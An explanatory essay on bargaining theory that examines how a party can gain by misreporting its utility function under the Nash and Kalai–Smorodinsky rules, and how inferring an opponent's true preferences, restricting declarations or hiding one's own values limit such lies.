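# Inferring an opponent's true utility function to prevent deception in bargaining

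## What is deception in bargaining, and what does a utility function have to do with it?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how two parties divide the gain from a deal. Much of it assumes that each party knows what the other wants. When that assumption fails, one party can deceive the other. In a simple sale, a buyer might value a good at 100 and the seller might value it at 40, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If they agree to split the difference, the price is 70 and each makes a profit of 30. But the seller cannot see the buyer's value and has to ask for it. If the buyer answers "60", the price drops to 50, which raises the buyer's profit to 50 and cuts the seller's to 10.

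The buyer's deception works even if the seller doesn't believe the answer, because the two have agreed to set the price halfway between their declared values. To protect herself, the seller needs a source other than the buyer for the buyer's true value, and an agreement that lets her use it.

Splitting the difference works when two sides are bargaining over the price of a single good. For deals over several goods, or over tasks and risks, they need a more general way to write down what each side wants.

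### Utility functions

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries between outcomes. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took the idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and explained it with cars. A Mr Smith may expect a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose that Smith can rank all such prospects without contradicting himself, that small changes in the odds never make his ranking jump, and that he doesn't mind swapping one part of a lottery for something he likes equally well. Then there is a function $u$ that gives better prospects higher numbers and values a lottery at its average:

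$$u(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$$

Smith's utility scale runs from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best. An outcome has utility 0.8 if he is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$, because the change preserves every comparison between lotteries. It is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not the temperature. An agent who multiplies all his utilities by ten gives no new information about his preferences, and in particular doesn't show that he cares ten times as much as the other side.

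Although scale carries no information, the buyer's "60" matters because the most he would pay for the good is 100, and that amount doesn't depend on the scale. It compares two things he wants, the good and money. His utility from buying at price $p$ is $100 - p$, assuming that each unit of money is worth the same to him. He could also write it as $200 - 2p$ and would still refuse any price above 100. A buyer with utility $60 - p$ has different preferences, since he would refuse a price of 61.

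### Bargaining rules

The disagreement point, written $d = (d_1, d_2)$, is what each side gets if they make no deal. If the sale fails, the seller keeps the good and the buyer keeps his money. We can set both values to 0, because the zero of each utility scale is arbitrary. A deal needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement alone (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one side prefers and that leaves neither worse off. A sale at any price from 40 to 100 is a Pareto improvement on no sale. A sale at 70 allows no further Pareto improvement, because any other price would hurt one side.

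A bargaining rule takes both declared utility functions and the disagreement point and returns an outcome. More exactly, the utility functions turn the possible deals into a set $S$ of utility pairs, and the rule picks one pair from $S$. People can read a rule as a prediction of what rational people will settle on, or as an arbitrator's advice. Lying about one's utility function makes immediate sense under the second reading.

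The Nash solution is the best-known rule. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

$$N(S,d) = \arg\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d} (x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

The product is small if either factor is small, so a deal that leaves one side with little gain scores low. In the sale, the product is $(100-p)(p-40)$, which is largest at 70. With the false value, it becomes $(60-p)(p-40)$, which is largest at 50. Splitting the difference is therefore the Nash solution for people who value every extra unit of money the same.

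Nash derived the product from four conditions. The rule should leave no Pareto improvement unused, treat the sides alike when their positions are alike, ignore the choice of scale, and make the same choice if options it did not choose are removed. Because scale doesn't matter, we can rescale both utilities so that the point with the largest product is $(1,1)$. No available pair can then sum to more than 2. If one did, the sides could toss a weighted coin between that pair and $(1,1)$ and reach a product above 1. All the options therefore lie in a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. The first two conditions select $(1,1)$ from the larger set, so by the last condition the rule must also choose it from the original set.

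Bargaining does not require prices. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects without money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. According to their stated utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher product.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule with a different set of four conditions. They dropped the one about disappearing options and asked instead that new opportunities should never hurt a side if they leave the other side's best hope where it was. Write $a_i$ for that best hope, the most that side $i$ could get from any deal that the other would still accept. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is

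$$K(S,d) = \arg\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d}\; \min_i \frac{x_i - d_i}{a_i - d_i}$$

The rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With more than two parties, the fractions can differ if the set of options has an odd shape. In the sale, each side could gain at most 60, so each gets half of that and the price is again 70.

The rules give different results once attitudes to risk differ. In Kıbrıs's example, a candidate country negotiates with the European Union over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods. The country likes high tariffs and the Union low ones. With utilities $t$ and $1-t$, both rules give a tariff of 0.5. If the country's utility is instead $\sqrt{t}$, it still prefers higher tariffs, but it is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain tariff to a gamble with the same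 average. The Nash solution is then 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 0.38.

A utility function contains more information than a ranking or a price, and a bargainer can lie about that extra information too. Under the Nash solution, a country whose true utility is $\sqrt{t}$ can declare $t$ and get 0.5, while still truthfully reporting which tariffs it prefers.

Under either rule, a party gains nothing by misstating only the scale of its utilities. Doubling the Union's utilities, for example, leaves the tariff at 0.5. By contrast, the egalitarian rule, which equalises the raw gains, moves the tariff from 0.5 to 0.67 when the Union's utilities double, even though its preferences have not changed.

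### What a misreport is, and what it is not

A misreport is a declared utility function that differs from the true one by more than its scale and zero point. People also call several other negotiating tactics deceptive, and knowing what the other side values helps more against some of these than others.

A bluff, as used here, concerns what someone will do. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to twenty and a seller who knows this. The buyer announces that he is resolved not to go above sixteen. He hasn't hidden how much he would pay, and he may not have said anything false. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) argue in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bombast unless the person making it would gain by carrying it out. A seller who knows the buyer's utility function can check whether he would,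 so knowing the buyer's values does help against bluffs.

Schelling, however, described a way for a buyer to gain an advantage even when the seller knows his true incentives. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, and he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, or else forfeit 5,000. At a price of 17,000, he would gain 3,000 on the house but lose 5,000 on the bet, so his refusal is sincere. A seller who understood his incentives perfectly would only confirm that she has to accept 16,000 or keep the house. Inferring the buyer's values can't undo this tactic, because he has changed his incentives rather than lying about them.

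A buyer may also lie about facts, for example by understating his income or inventing a larger family. Schelling remarks that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, since an honest party can call in a doctor or show audited books. Tastes can't be audited in this way. The two kinds of lie can overlap, because a buyer who understates his income presumably hopes the seller will infer that the most he would pay is lower. But the seller can check the income without knowing anything about the buyer's preferences.

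A buyer who refuses to name a figure is not lying, according to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls the most widely accepted. A lie, on that definition, is a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe, and a refusal makes no such statement. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives a formal definition, in which a message names a set of possible states of the world and is a lie if the actual state lies outside the set. A buyer whose true figure is 100 and who says "somewhere between 50 and 200" has told the truth but withheld the exact figure.

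Sobel defines deception separately, by its effect. A message deceives if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. By this standard, a vague answer can deceive without being a lie, and a lie that everyone sees through may deceive nobody. Such a lie still changes the price, though, if the bargaining rule takes declarations at face value. Sobel also uses "bluff" more widely, for any deception that benefits the deceiver.

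A party can stay silent without having anything bad to hide. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a job applicant called Sally knows which of two tasks a firm should do. If she tells the firm, it hires her for that task and she gets a payoff of 2. If she stays silent, it hires her as a manager who will choose the task, and she gets 3. She prefers silence whichever task is right, so the firm can't infer the right task from her silence.

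### Private information, and why the two sides can't just talk

Private information is what one side knows and the other cannot observe. In bargaining, it is mainly an agent's utility function, and theorists call each utility function the agent might have a "type". Nash excluded private information from the start by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, dropped that assumption and had a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers. In the version that *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. This is the same as the opening sale, except that both sides now hide their values and both know it.

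Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, work out what happens when every value in a range is equally likely. If the range is 0 to 100, then in the most efficient equilibrium a seller with value $s$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}s + 25$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + 8\tfrac{1}{3}$. The seller at 40 asks for about 51.7, which is 11.7 above the seller's value, and the buyer at 100 offers 75, which is 25 below the buyer's value. They trade at about 63.3.

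A buyer whose value really is 60 offers about 48.3. This is below the seller's 51.7, so they make no deal, even though both would have gained from trading at 50. In this equilibrium, people trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 25, and about 16% of the possible gains from trade are lost.

Ausubel and colleagues give a proof of a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that if the two sides cannot be sure that a trade is worth making, no voluntary procedure can capture every gain from trade without an outside subsidy. The theorem assumes that the buyer's and seller's values are independent and that neither side minds risk. It also assumes that these values are private, so it does not apply if the seller finds out the buyer's value.

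Talking is the obvious remedy, and it sometimes works. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who is applying for one of two jobs at a firm, one demanding and one easy. In their first case, she enjoys the demanding job only if her ability is high and the easy job only if it is low, and the firm wants the same match. The firm can believe what she says about her ability, because lying would get her a job she wouldn't enjoy. In the second case, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She would then say the same thing whether her ability was high or low, so the firm learns nothing from what she says.

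Our buyer is close to the second case. Whether the good is worth 60 or 100 to him, he would like the seller to think it is worth 60, so she cannot infer his true value when he says "60". Their interests still partly align, because he does not want her to put his value below 40, where there would be no sale. Farrell and Rabin describe models with such partly shared interests, in which a small incentive to exaggerate makes precise statements unbelievable but leaves vague ones believable.

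People are also more honest than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment in which subjects who could talk before they bargained captured more of the gains than the theoretical maximum, and they suggest that some people tell the truth even when it is against their interest. But this doesn't much help a seller who has reason to distrust her opponent.

She can look for evidence beyond what the opponent chooses to tell her. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) argued that a liar who knows the other side's preferences can do far more damage under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions than the opening sale suggests. He also asked whether a fairly good estimate of the liar's preferences would keep the damage small. His follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, lists several defences. One is to work out what the opponent really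 values from its code, history and reactions, perhaps while refusing to trade with anyone who makes this hard, or offering them only trades that a liar cannot exploit. This raises the questions of whether one side can learn the other's real values well enough to make lying useless, and what it should do if it cannot.

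## How much can a bargainer gain by lying about what it values?

The buyer who answered "60" could have gained more if he had known that the seller would accept any price above 40. He could then have answered "41", paid 40.50 and kept 59.50 of the 60 that the two of them stood to gain from the sale. Armstrong argued that a liar with this kind of knowledge can do about as well under the best-known bargaining rules. In *Lying in negotiations* he extended the argument to bargaining rules in general.

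### The liar picks the outcome

Armstrong assumes that two sides have agreed on a bargaining rule that depends only on their declared utility functions and the disagreement point. One side declares her utilities honestly. The other side knows her utilities and which outcomes are possible, and can declare anything he likes.

An outcome is admissible if the rule would choose it for at least one utility function the opponent could declare. Armstrong's theorem is that an opponent who lies can get whichever admissible outcome he likes best. The proof is that if $O$ is admissible, the rule chooses $O$ for some declared utility function $u_O$, so he only has to declare $u_O$.

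How much the other side's lie hurts the honest side depends on which outcomes are admissible. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, these include every outcome that both sides prefer to no deal, so the honest side is sure to gain something, but the gain may be tiny.

Suppose the two sides can choose among three deals, or agree on a lottery between them:

| | Honest side's utility | Liar's true utility | Liar's mild lie | Liar's big lie |
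|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 9 | 1 | −1 | −20 |
| Deal B | 6 | 6 | −1 | −20 |
| Deal C | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the true utilities, the product of the two sides' gains is 9 for A, 36 for B and 9 for C. No lottery has a product above 36, so the Nash solution is B and each side gets 6.

The liar prefers C. He declares −20 for A and B and 1 for C, in effect claiming that he would rather walk away than accept A or B. C is now the only deal that appears to benefit both sides, so the rule selects it. His true utility rises from 6 to 9, and hers falls from 6 to 1.

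The mild lie also makes C the only one of the three deals that appears to benefit both sides, but it doesn't get him C for certain, because the rule also considers lotteries. In a lottery with probability $p$ of A and otherwise C, the declared gains are $1+8p$ for her and $1-2p$ for him. The product is

$$(1+8p)(1-2p)$$

which is largest at $p = 3/16$. It is then about 1.56, compared with 1 for C alone, so the rule chooses the lottery. The mild lie still pays, though. The liar's true expected utility is 7.5, which is more than the 6 he would get by being honest, and hers is 2.5.

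C has declared utilities of $(1,1)$, so the Nash solution picks it for certain as long as no other deal has declared utilities that sum to more than 2. A is worth 9 to her, so he has to declare −7 or less for it. B is worth 6 to her, so −4 or less is enough. His −20 leaves a wide margin. The less he wants to leave her, the more extreme his declaration has to be. If C were worth only 0.1 to her, A would be 90 times as good for her as C, and he would have to declare −88 or less for A.

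The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not protect her either. It also selects B with the true utilities, but after the big lie it selects a lottery with about a 99% chance of C and a 1% chance of A. This lottery is worth about 8.9 to the liar, and he can get even closer to 9 by exaggerating further. Armstrong thinks this is in a way worse than the failure of the Nash solution, because using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution means giving up on maximising anything in order to be fair, and one would hope to get some safety in return.

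The liar needs to know what his opponent wants. If he tells the big lie but C is actually worth −1 to her, no deal or lottery appears to benefit both sides, and he gets 0 instead of the 6 he would have got by being honest.

### Why a fixed disagreement point doesn't help

Some rules calculate the disagreement point, which is what each side keeps if the talks fail, from what the two sides declare. This gives a liar one more thing to manipulate. Setting the point independently of those declarations, for example by contract, removes that opportunity, but a bargainer can still lie about how the deals compare with it, as the liar in the example did.

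A better disagreement point raises the minimum that the honest side will accept. Suppose she has an offer from someone else that is worth 5 to her, so she would now refuse C. With the true utilities, the Nash solution becomes a lottery between A and B that gives her about 7.3 and him about 3.8. By lying, he can instead get a lottery between B and C that gives her barely more than 5 and him almost 6.6, so he still takes nearly all of the gain from their deal.

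A cleverer rule would not solve the problem either, unless the two sides gave up something they probably want. In an earlier post, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong showed that every rule rewards some lie if it leaves no Pareto improvement unused and treats the sides alike when their positions are alike. His proof uses one set of declarations that could have come from either of two different liars.

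Players X and Y declare five deals, each written as X's utility followed by Y's: $(0,1)$, $(0.95,0.4)$, $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(0.55,0.55)$. Some lottery between $(0,1)$ and $(0.95,0.4)$ is better for both players than either of the last two deals. The rule's outcome must therefore lie on the line from $(0,1)$ to $(0.95,0.4)$ or on the line from $(0.95,0.4)$ to $(1,0)$.

- Perhaps Y is lying, and the deal declared as $(0.95,0.4)$ is really $(0.95,0.95)$. Honesty would have given both players 0.95. If the rule picks a lottery between this deal and $(0,1)$, Y really gets more than 0.95.
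- Perhaps X is lying, and the deals declared as $(0.95,0.4)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$ are really $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$. Honesty would have given both players 0.55. If the rule picks anything from $(0.95,0.4)$ to $(1,0)$, X really gets at least 0.6.

The declarations are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same outcome, and one of the two liars benefits. The proof doesn't cover rules that waste some of the gains from trade, such as tossing a coin and letting the winner decide everything.

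This earlier proof shows only that a lie sometimes benefits the liar, and the gain could be very small. The later theorem is more worrying because it establishes how much the liar can gain.

### When both sides lie

Suppose she stops being honest and copies his big lie, declaring 1 for A and −20 for B and C. Each side now claims that only its own favourite deal is acceptable, so no deal or lottery appears to benefit both. They end up with no deal and get 0 each, when they could have had 6 each. Armstrong expects this result whenever both sides lie in this way, unless one deal is better for both than all the others.

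But these two lies are poor replies to each other. If she insists on A, he gets 0 by insisting on C and at least 1 by giving in. Each lie was the best choice against an honest opponent, but now both sides are lying. Armstrong left open whether several rounds of lying and counter-lying would reach a stable outcome.

Economists had already studied that question using distortion games, in which each side chooses a utility function to declare, the bargaining rule turns the declarations into an outcome, and each side judges the outcome by its true utility function. A Nash equilibrium of the game (which is different from the Nash solution) is a pair of declarations such that neither side could do better by changing only its own.

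Most of this work is about dividing goods, and it restricts the utility functions people can declare. These must be increasing, so that more is better than less, and concave, so that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. Someone with a concave utility function never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain. With these restrictions, the outcome when both sides lie is much better than Armstrong expected.

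### Dividing a single good

The simplest case is one unit of a good that two sides can split in any proportion, where both get nothing if they fail to agree. One side gets a share $x$ and the other gets $1-x$. Suppose that they declare utilities $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are above 0 and at most 1. An exponent of 1 means that the side doesn't mind risk, and lower exponents mean more aversion to it. The Nash solution maximises

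$$x^a(1-x)^b$$

It is easier to maximise the logarithm, $a\ln x + b\ln(1-x)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{b}{1-x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The exponents act as weights, so the first side's share grows with $a$ whatever $b$ is. That side should therefore declare $a = 1$ even if its true exponent is much lower. The other side should declare $b = 1$ for the same reason, and they then split the good equally.

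*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that for concave utility functions in general, a linear declaration is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other declaration whatever the opponent does. Kıbrıs gives the example of a candidate country negotiating a tariff with the European Union. If the Union declares a square root function, the country still gains by declaring $t$ instead of $\sqrt{t}$, which raises the tariff from 1/2 to 2/3.

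A liar can still gain a lot from an honest opponent here. If both sides have a true exponent of 0.1 and declare it honestly, each gets half of the good. If one side declares 1 instead, it gets $1/1.1$, or about 91%. The other side can easily protect itself by also declaring 1, which guarantees it at least half without needing to know the liar's true exponent.

This guarantee holds for every concave function that the liar might declare, not only for powers of $x$. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits Sobel with discovering that it matters for distortion games. The guarantee holds because the Nash solution always gives each side at least half of the most it could get from any acceptable deal, measured in its declared utility. If we rescale both utilities so that the solution is at $(1,1)$, no available pair sums to more than 2, as in Nash's proof. Even a deal that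 gives one side everything is worth at most 2 to that side, and the solution is worth 1. For a side that has declared a linear utility function, half of the maximum utility is half of the good.

### Why the two conclusions differ

The half-of-the-maximum guarantee also holds in the example with A, B and C, but it gives the honest side very little. After the big lie, her best outcome among those the liar claims he would accept is a lottery with a 20/21 chance of C and a 1/21 chance of A. This is worth about 1.4 to her, so the guarantee is about 0.7. The liar has lowered the maximum itself by claiming that A and B are worse for him than no deal.

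A bargainer couldn't tell this lie if the two sides were dividing a good and had to declare increasing utility functions. He would have to claim that he prefers nothing to 40% of the good, which an increasing function doesn't allow. The most the honest side can hope for is still the whole good, so half of it is worth having.

The restriction to concave functions prevents a bargainer from falsely claiming to enjoy risk, which can gain him more than declaring a linear utility function. Suppose the honest side's utility is the square root of her share. A liar who declares a linear utility function gets 2/3 of the good. If he can also claim to enjoy risk, he can declare $1-\sqrt{1-x}$, where $x$ is his share. This function is increasing but not concave. The two declared utilities then always sum to 1, so their product is largest when both are 1/2. Her utility is 1/2 when her share is 1/4, so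 he gets 3/4.

Gómez studied what happens when both sides can make such claims. He thinks restricting claims to concave utilities makes sense if an arbitrator can impose it, but otherwise sees no reason why a liar would claim only risk-averse preferences. In his version, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the declared utilities don't produce a convex set of options. He found that there is no longer a dominant strategy. Any efficient division can be an equilibrium if both sides truly like it at least as much as the coin toss. In other equilibria, both sides claim too much and end up tossing the coin.

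In one example, two people divide two goods, and the first is truly more risk-averse than the second. If both declared their utilities honestly, the first would get a third of everything. If they can declare only concave utility functions, both lie and the result is an equal split. Without that restriction, the first person's share can be anything from a quarter to a half. Whoever can commit to a declaration first has the advantage, because the other must then choose a declaration that still allows an agreement.

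The restrictions amount to knowing something about the opponent in advance. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, interprets concavity as the assumption that everyone knows the agents are risk-averse. Knowing that the opponent prefers more to less is a weaker assumption, and it already rules out the most damaging lie, so a bargainer may not need to learn everything about her opponent to defend herself. But whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what is being bargained over. Most people want more money, but a bargainer might honestly consider a particular policy or joint project worse than no deal, so the other side can't dismiss such a claim in advance.

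### Dividing several goods

With more than one good, bargainers can also lie about which goods they prefer. If everyone knows how each side ranks bundles of goods, the result is similar to the single-good case, with each side declaring the least concave utility function that fits its known ranking. If the rankings are private too, there is no dominant strategy, because the best lie depends on what the other side declares.

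Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that bargainers who lie about their utilities can reach an outcome that a market would produce from their true ones. In this market, both sides have the same income and buy whatever they like best at fixed prices, which are set so that their purchases use up exactly what is available. Economists call the result a Walrasian allocation, and it is "constrained" if neither side can plan to buy more of a good than exists. Under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, any constrained Walrasian allocation with equal incomes is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game.

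An example helps explain how lies could lead to such a reasonable outcome. Suppose two people each have four loaves of bread and four bottles of wine, which they keep if they don't make a deal. If they could have any eight items, one would choose six loaves and two bottles, and the other would choose two loaves and six bottles. Both lie and say they value a loaf and a bottle equally.

By the wine-lover's declaration, his starting goods are worth eight items, so the rule must leave him with at least eight of the sixteen. The bread-lover can therefore get at most eight, whatever she declares. Her favourite eight are six loaves and two bottles, so if she already gets these, no other lie can do better. The same is true for him, so each person's lie in effect sets the prices at which the other can trade.

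Kıbrıs uses this argument to prove the result for people who start with different goods, and for every rule that picks a Pareto efficient outcome and leaves nobody worse off than they would be with no deal. He also proves a converse for two people. If both declare linear utility functions in equilibrium, the outcome must be a constrained Walrasian allocation. With more than two people, the converse holds if each person prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks at least one good.

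There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, both people in the example claim that bread and wine are interchangeable, so by their declarations they have nothing to gain from trading. Every split that gives each person eight items looks as good as the one they started with. They reach the right split only because Kıbrıs's game has a tie-breaking step in which each side also proposes an allocation. Second, the market-like outcomes are not the only equilibria. Gómez points out that Sobel gave an example of equilibria with declarations that aren't linear, and nobody had characterised the full set.

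Lying can also prevent a deal in equilibrium, even if all the declarations are concave. Kıbrıs gives an example with a public good, which everyone can use once someone has paid for it. To take a simple case, suppose that each unit of the good costs 1 and is worth 0.7 to each of two people. Both would gain by sharing the cost equally, but both declare that a unit is worth only 0.2. The rule can't charge either of them more than 0.2 per unit, so if one of them raised their declaration to get the good, they would have to pay the remaining 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 it is worth to them. Neither can gain by changing only their own declaration, so the good is never built, and the collapse that Armstrong expected is stable.

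### Armstrong's four responses

Armstrong was not working with a restricted set of declarations, and he concluded that there does not seem to be a principled way of getting rid of liars. In *Lying in negotiations* he lists four things that a bargainer could do instead:

- Use only bargaining rules that are difficult to exploit. He calls this "the counsel of despair", because it gives up most of the gains from trade.
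- Find out the opponent's true utility function.
- Hide one's own utility function, since the liar in the theorem has to know it.
- Deal with many parties, so that it is harder to find one false utility function that exploits them all.

Readers of the post commented that the first response is common in practice, for example when a seller sets a take-it-or-leave-it price without asking about the buyer's utilities. They also pointed out that people often bargain with each other repeatedly, so a liar who succeeds too often may lose his reputation or the trust of the people he bargains with.

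The example with A, B and C gives some idea of how much hiding would help. Suppose the liar doesn't know whether C is worth 1 or −1 to the other side. The big lie gets him 9 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it only beats honesty, which gets him 6 either way, if he is more than two-thirds sure that she would accept C. The mild lie is safer, because it gets him 7.5 if C is worth 1 to her and 6.6 if it is worth −1. Hiding her values therefore protects her from the most extreme lie but not from a moderate one. The same numbers apply if he has to make one declaration to a crowd in which only some people would accept C. Armstrong says it is unclear how exploitable a rule remains when both sides hide their utilities.

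Inferring the opponent's true utility function from its code, history and reactions would counter the lie directly. Armstrong adds that a bargainer could refuse to deal with "those who don't make their true utility easy to discover", or offer them only trades that a liar can't exploit.

Two bargainers who both hide their utility functions and refuse to deal with opaque opponents will never trade. A bargainer who demands openness may therefore have to be open herself, which gives an opponent who successfully fakes his own values the knowledge he needs to exploit her.

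## What counts as an opponent's true utility function, and how exactly must it be known?

To check an opponent's declaration, a bargainer doesn't need to know everything the opponent cares about. Kıbrıs points out that two negotiations with the same utility pairs and disagreement point have the same solution under any of the standard rules, even if one is about tariffs and the other about wages.

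To work out the pairs, she has to know how the opponent ranks the possible deals, how he feels about taking risks over them, and how good or bad no deal would be for him. She can ignore the scale and zero point of his utilities, and his feelings about outcomes that can't arise. But a deal she would refuse on its own can still matter, because it might be a prize in a lottery she would accept.

Some versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also calculate each side's best possible outcome from all possible deals, including those the other side would refuse. Armstrong noticed that a liar can exploit this by claiming to love a deal the other side hates. The rule will never select that deal, but his claim keeps his declared best outcome high while he understates the value of the deals he wants to avoid.

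She has to learn more than the opponent's ranking. If two people are dividing a cake and both want more of it, their rankings are alike. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *thirteen ways to split a cake* explains, a rule based only on rankings must then treat them the same unless they would fare differently without a deal.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that such a rule can't find a compromise when two sides have a continuous range of deals to choose from. To see why, suppose in the tariff example that the country's utility is $t$ and the European Union's is $1-t$. Replacing these with $t^2$ and $1-t^2$ doesn't change how either side ranks the tariffs. The two utilities still sum to 1, so the set of possible utility pairs is also the same. A rule that picks the pair $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ therefore gives a tariff of 0.5 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. The only tariffs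 that stay the same are 0 and 1, where one side gets everything. According to Kıbrıs, the only two-sided rules that depend on rankings alone are those that let one side dictate the outcome and the one that always chooses no deal.

When the results of a deal are uncertain, the opponent's beliefs matter as well. A buyer who would pay 60 for a mining claim may be sure that it is worth 60 to him, or he may think it has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He showed that for its policy to be Pareto optimal, the machine must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs. This presumably gives the players a reason to lie about their beliefs as well as their utility functions.

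### Why attitude to risk changes the split

Two people divide one unit of a good. Her utility equals her share, and his equals the square root of his share. The Nash solution gives him only a third, just as it gave the risk-averse country a tariff of 0.33. His attitude to risk matters even though nobody is offering him a gamble, because the talks might fail whenever he holds out for more.

Say they are considering an equal split, and each wonders whether to hold out for another 1% of the good. She would accept up to about a 2% risk of ending up with nothing. He would accept only about 1%, because the extra share adds less to his utility. If he gets a third and she gets two-thirds, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%. The Nash solution is the split at which these risks are equal. If $x$ is his share, $u(x)$ is his utility and $v(x)$ is hers from what remains, the condition is

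$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = -\frac{v'(x)}{v(x)}$$

Each side of the equation is the risk of breakdown that one bargainer would accept per unit of extra share.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that if one bargainer is more averse than another to every gamble, anyone does better bargaining with the more risk-averse one. The result, which Rausser and Simon (2016) restate in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, holds for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

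Rausser and Simon add that some risks matter much more than others. They show that for any bargainer, there could be a tougher one who is more averse to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or a similarly bad deal. An opponent who avoids risk when choosing between good deals may therefore still be a tough bargainer.

To see how much breakdown matters, suppose a second opponent also has a square-root utility function, but has an offer from someone else that is worth as much to him as 2.5% of the good. No deal then gives him a utility of $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.158, and the Nash solution maximises

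$$(\sqrt{x} - 0.158)(1-x)$$

He gets 40% of the good instead of a third. She couldn't tell the two opponents apart just by watching them choose between possible deals.

She needs little information to check whether a particular split is right. For the Nash solution, she has to know how much risk of breakdown the opponent would accept for a slightly larger share. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she has to know what chance of getting everything, and otherwise nothing, he would like as much as his share. Under that rule, the first opponent gets about 38% and she gets the other 62%, and each of them likes their share as much as a 62% chance of everything.

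Whether an opponent pretends to be more or less risk-averse than he is depends on how the two sides reach a deal, so a negotiator can't assume that every opponent will try to look less risk-averse. Martin Osborne analysed a simple bargaining model with private information and found that a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse.

### How much damage an error does

Armstrong asked whether a liar could still do much harm to a bargaining partner who had a fairly good estimate of his preferences. If they are dividing a single good, he mostly can't. If his utility is $x^a$ and his partner's is $(1-x)^b$, where $x$ is his share, he gets $a/(a+b)$ of the good. With a true exponent of 0.5 against his partner's 1, he gets 33.3% by being honest and 50% by declaring an exponent of 1.

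Suppose she has evidence that his exponent is between 0.45 and 0.55, and they have agreed that he can only declare a number in that range. His share must then be between 31.0% and 35.5%, and his best lie gains him about 2 percentage points instead of 17.

If he overstates his exponent by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, his share $x$ rises by about $x(1-x)\varepsilon$. Since $x(1-x)$ is at most a quarter, overstating the exponent by 10% gains him at most about 2.5% of the good.

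She could also ignore his declaration and use her own estimate of 0.5. He would then have no reason to lie about his exponent, but errors in her estimate could hurt him. If his true exponent were 0.55, he would get 33.3% instead of the 35.5% he should get.

Mistakes about the disagreement point can do her more harm. Suppose she knows his exponent exactly, but he falsely claims to have another offer worth 2.5% of the good. As in the earlier calculation, he gets 40%, so the lie gains him about three times as much as overstating his exponent by 10%. A very risk-averse person gets a lot of utility from a small share, so even a small alternative makes failing to reach a deal much less frightening. If his utility were linear, the same lie would only raise his share from 50% to 51.25%.

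Even rough knowledge would have helped the honest side in the example with deals A, B and C, where the liar got C by claiming that A and B were worse for him than no deal. If she knew only that he preferred all three to no deal, then A, which is worth 9 to her, would count as acceptable. The half-of-the-maximum guarantee would therefore give her at least 4.5, and he could get at most 6.9.

A somewhat better estimate could make lying useless. C is really 1.5 times as good for him as B. The Nash solution remains B unless he declares C to be more than about 1.83 times as good, because below that ratio no lottery has a higher product than B alone. If her evidence rules out ratios above 1.83, he can't do better than tell the truth.

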